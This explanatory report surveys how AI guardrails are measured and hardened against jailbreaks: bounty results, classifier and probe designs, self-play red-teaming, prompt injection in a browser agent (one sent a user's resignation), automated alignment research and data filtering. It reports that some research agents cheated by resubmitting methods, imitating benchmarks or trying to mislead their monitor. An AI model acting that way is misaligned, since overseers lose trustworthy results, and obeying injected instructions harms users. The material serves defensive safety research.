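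A stored attack also never changes, whereas a real attacker drops what fails and adjusts what nearly works. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to keep following its higher-priority instructions when a user, or text the model reads while working, contradicts them. On one fixed set of attacks, its score rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers then trained another model to attack the retrained model on a different set of tasks. The attacking model's success rate started low and gradually climbed, although the defending model stayed the same.

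Fixed tests can also undervalue a defence. Guo and colleagues added an output monitor, a second model that checks each reply for violations. Extra defences of this kind barely improved the retrained model's results on stored attacks, and some made them worse. But the monitor significantly slowed the attacking model's progress, so a developer relying only on fixed tests might have left it out.

### Better measures than a pass rate

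Time to first failure is the number of working hours before someone gets past the guardrail. Testers often average only the hours of the people who succeeded, which leaves out everyone who gave up. Suppose one person succeeds after 30 hours and nine others give up after 50 hours each. The average time to success is 30 hours, but the group spent 480 hours to get past the guardrail once, and an attacker deciding whether to start would want to know the larger figure.

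Failures per thousand attempts allows for how often people tried:

*failure rate = 1,000 × failures / attempts*

Counting successful attacks per attempt makes a long test comparable with a short one, provided the attempts are of similar quality. Someone who sends thousands of computer-generated variations can lower the rate even if the guardrail is no stronger.

Breadth is how many different harmful requests one jailbreak works on. It matters most for complicated projects such as building a weapon, where someone without training would need correct help at many steps. Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

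The last measure is how much capability the attacker loses, since a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on the GPQA Diamond science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing scores 25%, so the model kept about half of its margin above guessing with the first jailbreak and about 15% with the second. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that do less damage to the answers.

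### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic has published several of these measures for successive versions of one guardrail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original version. On chemical weapons, for example, its constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training wrote questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and reworded these examples to produce more, and added attacks generated by a language model. They also included harmless material from contractors to reduce false positives. Starting from written rules avoids the shortage of real examples that OpenAI's moderation team faced. To cover a new danger, the developer can change the rules and generate new data.

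Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier read the reply without the prompt and estimated at every token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a threshold, the system stopped the reply partway.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, nobody got more than six.

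One report seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the software around the classifier and did not count it. Excluding it makes sense when testing a classifier, but a real attacker could have used the fault. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues later advised developers to test the whole system.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for general use. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained another version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. They tested this version only with automated attacks, and it blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming were spent on the prototype, so the paper doesn't show that one guardrail both withstood that testing and kept the increase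 in refusals to 0.38 percentage points.

### Judging the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the 2025 design, so they replaced its two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that evaluates each part of a reply together with the prompt. Whether a reply is harmful can depend on context, as Dinan and colleagues had found with insults. The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run because a larger model had to process every reply.

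To save money, the researchers put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the exchange classifier. A harmful exchange that the small classifier missed would never reach the larger one, so they set the small one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the small classifier made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone.

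The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the generator's own activations. For each token, the probe calculates

*p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)*

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and *σ* is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The generator has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

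Training the probe was difficult because each label applied to a whole exchange. Two conversations about cleaning products may begin identically before one turns to ventilation and the other to making gas. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared beginning towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could give the beginning a low score without penalty. They also averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not stop a reply.

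On about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, a probe combined with an external classifier did better than either alone, and better than two external classifiers together. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the external classifier's, so the two were less likely to miss the same attack. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the two share the decision:

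*z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier*

Each *z* is a score before it is converted to a probability. If the probe gives 2 (a probability of 0.88) and the classifier gives −1 (0.27), the combined score is 0.65, or a probability of about 0.66.

### Thirteen failures, then two

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design. The table gives computing costs relative to that version.

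| System | High-risk failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rebuilt 2025 design** | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| **Exchange classifier** | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.038% | 150 |
| **Two-stage system** | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| **Final system with probe** | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

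The exchange classifier failed at less than half the rate of the rebuilt 2025 design, but with so few failures the difference could be due to chance. Suppose the two systems were equally strong. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of their combined 921,000 attempts, so each of the 15 failures had a 24.5% chance of occurring there. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

*P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 · 0.245 · 0.755¹⁴ + 105 · 0.245² · 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25*

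The author calculated this one-sided *p*-value and the other significance estimates below. A gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would appear by chance about one time in four.

Together, the three newer systems had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt design. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045 for this comparison. That is moderate evidence of real progress, but it is weaker than it looks because pooling the systems after seeing the results makes a low probability easier to obtain. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although one skilled person may account for several failures.

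The final system's rate is particularly uncertain because it is based on a single failure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one failure in 8 million attempts to one in 36,000. The rebuilt design's rate, one in 53,000, falls within that range.

The hours show no clear trend either. Four jailbreaks of the rebuilt design answered all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours. The only such jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The two-stage system's five high-risk failures took an average of 33 hours, and the final system's one failure took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system's quickest failure took as long to find. But a system with 13 failures has 13 chances of a quick one, so its shortest time would probably be lower even if each failure were equally hard to find.

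The researchers also estimated that participants spent 1,736 hours in total on the final system. This is almost 58 times as long as the successful red-teamer reported, and it is a better guide to what an attacker of average skill in that group should expect. The participants made about 114 attempts per hour, so software probably generated many of them.

The new design itself may have cut refusals by only about a third, from 0.073% with the rebuilt 2025 design to 0.05% with the final system. Anthropic's headline comparison shows a larger drop because it starts from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. On 10 million exchanges a day, the headline comparison implies 33,000 fewer false alarms, while the closer one implies 2,300. Even the closer comparison is imperfect, since its two rates came from different periods of traffic.

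The reduction in computation is much more certain, because that estimate doesn't depend on a handful of failures. The final system needs 3.5% of the computation of the rebuilt design. If that design added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues' version did, the final system would add less than 1%. A developer could then protect far more of its traffic.

### Prizes, skill and changed rules

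Anthropic changed the competition partway through. For the two-stage and final systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes, offered free access with no credit limit, and raised the top prize to $35,000. These changes should have made failures easier to find, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they were.

Another change may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, so participants had less reason to submit a jailbreak that answered six questions but not all eight, even though it would still have counted as a high-risk failure. The guarded models also varied, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues thought the choice of model mattered little in their first comparison, because earlier work had found that robustness depended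 mainly on the classifiers. The published figures aren't enough to determine which change mattered most.

A prize also attracts only people who think the work is worth their time. Even if the organizers had paid the full $35,000 for the final system's one failure, participants would have averaged about $20 an hour. A specialist could earn more elsewhere, and someone with a valuable jailbreak might prefer to keep or sell it.

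The measured strength of the two-stage system depended on who attacked it. In the prize competition, no jailbreak got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the competition did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A developer's own test can prove that a failure exists, and it produces detailed logs that outsiders rarely see. It can also show which of two designs is stronger if similar people attack both under the same rules. A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence, especially since the developer decides when to stop testing and what to publish, and has a commercial interest in a good result.

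### OpenAI's test with 127 people

OpenAI's experiment allows a cleaner comparison because its red-teamers attacked each version of the model under the same rules. Each task had a higher-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word. The red-teamer had to get the model to break that instruction, and a short program checked whether it did. Guo and colleagues had retrained the model on the same kind of task, against an attacking model that revised its attempts after seeing how the current version responded.

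The 127 paid red-teamers worked remotely across the United States, and about half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. OpenAI added $30 to a prize for each person assigned to a particular system and type of task, and the successful participants split the prize. Most prizes came to $510. Someone who was the only one to solve a difficult task would receive the whole amount, so participants had a reason to work on hard tasks and keep their methods secret.

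| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-Mini** | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| **Retrained model** | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| **Retrained model with output monitor** | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Retraining cut the success rate per task by about two-thirds, even though people tried harder. The percentages correspond to about 98 successes before retraining and 31 afterwards, a difference far too large to be chance. The monitor's benefit is less certain, because it reduced successes from about 31 to 19, and a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in 20. People also made fewer attempts when the monitor was present, perhaps because they gave up sooner.

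The retrained model performed slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in chat fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results in science and mathematics hardly changed.

OpenAI's figures are not comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies counted different things as failures. An OpenAI red-teamer needed to break one simple rule once, while a high-risk failure in Anthropic's test required detailed answers to at least six questions about weapons. That difference is the main reason OpenAI's failure rate with the monitor, about two in 1,000 attempts, was some 400 times that of Anthropic's final system.

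### Tests by outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacks models from several developers and measures how long its experts take to jailbreak them. Its latest report of this kind, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

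The 40-fold increase is the clearest evidence from outside the companies that some guardrails have become harder to defeat. But it comes from comparing two unnamed systems, possibly from different developers, in biology, one of the best-defended subjects. Some other recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and attacks unrelated to biology often took much less time. Open-weight models were jailbroken very quickly. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

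UK AISI also found that more capable models were not necessarily better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The Institute attributes the strength of a guardrail mostly to the effort the developer puts into it.

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Because the two figures concern different subjects, the drop from seven hours for biology in 2025 to six hours here doesn't show that guardrails got weaker.

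The time an expert needs to defeat a guardrail can also fall because attack tools have improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A guardrail that took seven hours to defeat before such a method existed might take less time afterwards, even if nobody changed it.

Money is another way to measure effort. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6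 Sol, so it estimated the cost for those models at more than $14,200.

The FAR.AI results also give a rough idea of how much an attacker's skill matters. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Of 500 attacks that experts helped design, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Expert guidance therefore raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. These differences are so large that a guardrail's failure rate means little without a description of the people who attacked it.

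Finding no failures in 1,500 attacks suggests a true rate below about 0.2%, but only for attacks of the same kind. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling" because it covers only techniques that developers could already have defended against. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, according to its system card, *GPT-5.6*. Yet Penligent, a security vendor, writes that the same document reports universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of UK AISI's testing before launch, some of them developed within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none later. FAR.AI's attackers were also limited to public techniques, while UK AISI's experts could invent new ones.

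Developers have begun to agree on common measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Shared ratings would make it easier to compare the jailbreaks that different companies find. Comparing the guardrails would also require each company to report the hours spent by people who looked for jailbreaks and found none.

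## Finding and removing failures before release

Human red-teaming is slow and expensive. More than 350 people attacked Meta's Llama 2-Chat model over several months, according to Ge, Zhou and colleagues, who tried to give most of this work to a second language model in *MART* (2023). Developers have since automated more of the search for failures and begun to automate the repairs. They can also reduce what a guardrail has to catch by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or by offering its riskiest abilities only to vetted users.

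### Training an attacker alongside the defender

Ge and colleagues started with about 2,400 handwritten prompts that covered known kinds of harmful content and known styles of attack. They used about 1,700 for training and kept the rest for testing. The attacker and the defender both began as the same 65-billion-parameter model. Each round had five steps:

1. The attacker wrote new prompts similar to those that had worked in the previous round.
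2. The defender answered them.
3. Two reward models scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. The attacker trained on the prompts that had produced unsafe answers.
5. The defender trained on those of its own answers that had scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The helpfulness score kept the defender from learning to refuse everything. One flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the researchers left it out of the training data. Asked how people might avoid paying taxes, the defender explained that evasion is illegal and suggested questions to ask an accountant about legal tax savings. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and the researchers kept it.

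After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on the test prompts had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%, or by about 85%, as judged by the same safety reward model that had selected the training data. Human judges found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or about 54%. The reward model was therefore stricter than people before the training and more lenient afterwards, which suggests that the defender had learned to exploit some of its errors. On a second set of attacks, the reward model was stricter than the human judges throughout, so the over-optimisation was probably mild.

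The researchers stopped after the fourth round because only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still worked, too few to train on. They thought further progress would require attacks from outside the loop, including ones written by people.

In a much longer earlier experiment, described in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a discriminator to tell human replies in online discussions from machine-written ones. In each attack phase, a generator learned to write replies that the discriminator mistook for human, usually until the discriminator's accuracy fell below a set level. The discriminator then trained on those replies until its accuracy recovered. After about 30 turns, its accuracy stayed above 75% even at the end of a newly trained generator's attack phase.

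This game resembles a GAN, but the researchers made two changes. First, the discriminator trained on examples from all earlier turns, because one trained only on the latest attacks stopped recognising old ones. Second, they reset the attacker to its original version before each attack phase. Early attackers often won with ungrammatical replies, and it was hard to retrain such an attacker to write fluently. A fresh attacker could look for weaknesses that only well-written replies would reveal.

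With both changes, the discriminator was right 85% of the time against its most successful trained attacker, compared with 41% without them. The changes were not tested separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The advantage was smaller on replies sampled at random from GPT-3, which had not taken part in the game. The discriminator was right on 63% of these, compared with 46% for one trained in the ordinary way.

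### One model playing both sides

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a starting prompt as an attack, then answers the attack without seeing the reasoning behind it. A separate classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The model then learns from both roles.

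Half the starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these look suspicious. The attacker wins, and the defender loses points, if the defender gives a harmful answer to a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one.

The researchers proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, then for every prompt

*r(prompt, defender's answer) ≥ 0*

where *r* is the reward and a negative value means an unsafe answer. The proof assumes that the defender can always earn zero by refusing. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would do best to send it, and the defender would then gain by refusing it, so the two could not be at an equilibrium.

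The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It holds only at an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge training may never reach, and "unsafe" means only that the reward model gives a negative score. The theorem also assumes the attacker can find any prompt that works, but a trained attacker may never produce some of them.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against two of the five models the researchers trained.

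| Type of attack | 7 billion parameters, before | After | 14 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored adversarial prompts** | 86% | 49% | 74% | 37% |
| **Automated attacker, first method** | 31% | 19% | 22% | 11% |
| **Automated attacker, second method** | 56% | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| **Automated attacker using a whole conversation** | 88% | 80% | 76% | 66% |

More safety training alone does not explain the improvement. When the researchers trained the larger model against a fixed set of attacks instead, the stored prompts still succeeded 51% of the time. Self-play also added few false positives for this model, which answered 97% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, down from 99%, and slightly more of another set of harmless prompts than before.

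Attacks spread over a whole conversation remained highly effective. Each round of the training game had one attack and one answer, so the training never included longer attacks.

### Hardening a browser agent

OpenAI has used a trained attacker on a commercial product, the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The agent can read web pages and email, click links and send messages on the user's behalf. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone puts malicious instructions in material the agent will read. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

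OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to cause such failures. The attacker can try an attack in a simulator, read a record of what the agent thought and did, and revise the attack several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its attacker has more information than a real one would.

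The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against a newly found class of attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the update to all Atlas users. But it published no success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the agent improved. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

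### Do trained attackers try what people would try?

A trained attacker tends to repeat whatever works. When Liu and colleagues trained one against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The researchers sorted the attacks using a list of 35 known tactics. By a measure that gives little weight to rarely used tactics, the self-play attacker used the equivalent of 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the one trained against the fixed defender. The self-play attacker still made little use of most tactics on the list, and people can invent others that aren't on it.

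The language used in testing matters too. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, pointed out that earlier automated methods covered only English or only single prompts. Their method tested whole conversations in several languages. In languages other than English, it found up to 195% more failures than the standard test with single English prompts, although that figure combines the effects of language and longer conversations.

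OpenAI's automated attacker discovered strategies people had missed, which is good evidence that automation adds something. OpenAI did not report what share of human discoveries the attacker also made, which one would need to know to judge whether automation could replace people. UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6, despite OpenAI's large automated search, gives some reason to doubt that it could.

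This approach weakens the premise that attackers move second more than it weakens the other three premises behind the case for reactive defence. A developer can rehearse thousands of attacks and defences before release, using information that real attackers lack. But the possible inputs still far outnumber the ones tested, and the defender remains best protected against attacks like those it faced in training.

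### Automating the repair

Once a failure is found, someone must devise a correction that doesn't damage the rest of the model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger test on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

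For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to correct a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked. A monitoring model checked the code, mainly to make sure the agent wasn't using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip, and then a separate program scored the result. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

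The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the correction closed:

*share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

Raising a score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results using a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

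| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | 96% |
| **Deception** | 82% |
| **Prompt injection** | 79% |
| **Jailbreaks** | 67% |
| **Social bias** | 60% |
| **Privacy violation** | 57% |
| **Power seeking** | 41% |
| **Hallucination** | 40% |
| **Concealing uncertainty** | 39% |
| **Sycophancy** | 26% |

Each failure also had one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the best method beat the original model on all ten of these. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Developers who want a lasting correction therefore need several different tests of the same failure.

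### The comparison with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

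The researchers caution against treating this as a direct comparison because the human participants could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and improved on the original model. A person told of such a problem might have corrected it within an hour, as the agents could.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of five points, the highest score would still be about 13 points above the average. The researchers conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. At about $4 per hour for each agent, a full 48-hour run with five agents costs about $960 in model use, plus the cost of the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's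 time.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet had been optimising against the same automated audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. Anthropic's full training presumably had many other aims.

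### When no benchmark exists

The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method so that it might score higher by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

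*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns more broadly that if people judge an automated researcher's work, optimisation will tend to leave the mistakes those people are least likely to notice. This is over-optimisation with a human reviewer in place of the reward model. Several agents based on the same model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner partly avoid the problem with human reviewers because they use benchmarks to decide which method wins, but their results therefore apply only to failures that somebody has already found and learned to measure.

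Automated repair mainly weakens the premise that a patch protects much better against known failures than unknown ones, since the best methods worked on tests the agents had not seen. It could also shorten the time attackers have to exploit a jailbreak. It does nothing about failures that have no benchmark, and attackers can still adapt to the corrected model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

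Developers filter dangerous information out of training data because it is hard to get a model to explain something it never learned. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, since users can retrain them to remove a learned refusal. Earlier safeguards against such retraining usually failed within a few hundred training steps.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering lasts longer. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed documents related to biological threats in two stages:

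1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist and passed about 92% of them without further checks.
2. A classifier read the remaining 8% and decided which to remove.

Most of the filtering consisted of simple word searches, so it used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word searches had flagged.

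The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could resist. Restoring the knowledge therefore takes much more than a quick adjustment. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text, and a well-funded group with the right documents might still manage it.

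The evidence from other biological models is less complete. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left viral genomes out of its training data. Training it on those genomes afterwards improved some of its dual-use abilities. There is no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the original ability this restored.

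Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered models could still use dangerous material that appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A safeguard added after training helped, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the information. As models become better at searching and reasoning, their stored knowledge may matter less, which would make filtering less useful.

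### What filtering costs

A false positive in a chatbot's classifier denies a user an answer, but one in a data filter only removes a harmless document from the training data. Losing one document rarely matters, so O'Brien and colleagues could deliberately remove too much. But removing thousands of harmless documents on a subject could leave a model ignorant of it, and their finding that the model lost no ability covers only unrelated subjects. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless knowledge often share the same words, concepts and causes, so no filter can separate them cleanly. It proposes keeping dangerous sentences in the training data but marking them, so that the model can learn when to refuse.

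Some critics object to filtering training data in principle. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that filters used to remove dangerous documents can also suppress historical events or political views. People who use a filtered model may not know what is missing. The filter could also affect other developers' models if they train on the filtered data. Developers therefore have a good reason to disclose what they remove, although publishing a detailed list of dangerous documents would itself be risky.

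Filtering dangerous specialised knowledge out of the training data makes the huge number of possible inputs less of a problem, because the developer doesn't have to foresee every wording of a request if the model lacks the answer. Filtering offers little protection against insults or sycophancy, which require no special knowledge. It also still conflicts with legitimate use, since a vaccine researcher may need the material that was removed.

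### Stronger capabilities for vetted users

Access tiers address that conflict by giving different people different guardrails. OpenAI introduced tiered access for cybersecurity in February 2026 and added more tiers in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Many defenders needed this change because several companies' models had often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

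Bayes' rule explains why vetting users helps. Suppose that one in 100 people who ask a general chatbot for exploit code is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 vetted professionals. A classifier receives the same request from one person in each group, and its wording is ten times as common among malicious users as among honest ones. The probability of malice is about 9% for the member of the public and 0.1% for the professional. If letting one harmful request through is as bad as blocking 20 harmless ones, the developer should block any request with a probability of malice above 1/21, or about 5%. It should therefore refuse the member of the public and help the professional.

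OpenAI now calls its scheme Daybreak and has three levels of access:

| Level | What users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | General models with the usual safeguards | No application needed |
| **Daybreak Blue** | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware | Individuals and organisations |
| **Daybreak Red** | Specialised cybersecurity models and fewer refusals on more of the general ones, for work such as authorised break-in tests | Businesses and other organisations |

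People who apply for Blue must be adults, verify their identity, pay for an eligible plan and own a physical security key. OpenAI may still turn them down. It also forbids members from sharing their access or testing systems without permission.

These requirements make stolen accounts less likely, but they also exclude some honest people. An independent researcher, however skilled, can't normally apply for Red, and a student may not be able to afford a subscription and a key. Blue members also get the standard safeguards on Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, though the company says it is working to change this. When choosing whom to admit, OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which probably favours established organisations. Small companies and charities face attackers too, and may have the most to gain from a capable assistant.

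OpenAI could reduce this unfairness by admitting more people, but that would make vetting harder. In April, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. If 100,000 people applied and each application took half an hour to review, the work would occupy about 27 reviewers for a year. Automated identity checks are faster, but they don't establish what an applicant intends to do. A larger scheme also has more accounts to protect. If criminals took over one account in 1,000, they would have five in a scheme with 5,000 members and 100 in one with 100,000.

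Tiered access weakens the premise that a strict guardrail must block too much legitimate use, at least for people admitted to the restricted version. Everyone else still uses a version whose guardrail has to work against unknown attacks. If the public and restricted versions share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, a jailbreak of the public version may also unlock some of the restricted abilities.

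Filtering could remove that connection if it kept the public version from learning the dangerous material. Training two large models from scratch would be expensive, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that a developer could train the filtered model first and then teach a copy the missing subject fairly efficiently. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method that confines the dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during a single training run. The developer keeps the complete model for vetted users and deletes those parameters from the public version. So far the researchers have tried this only on models too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities.
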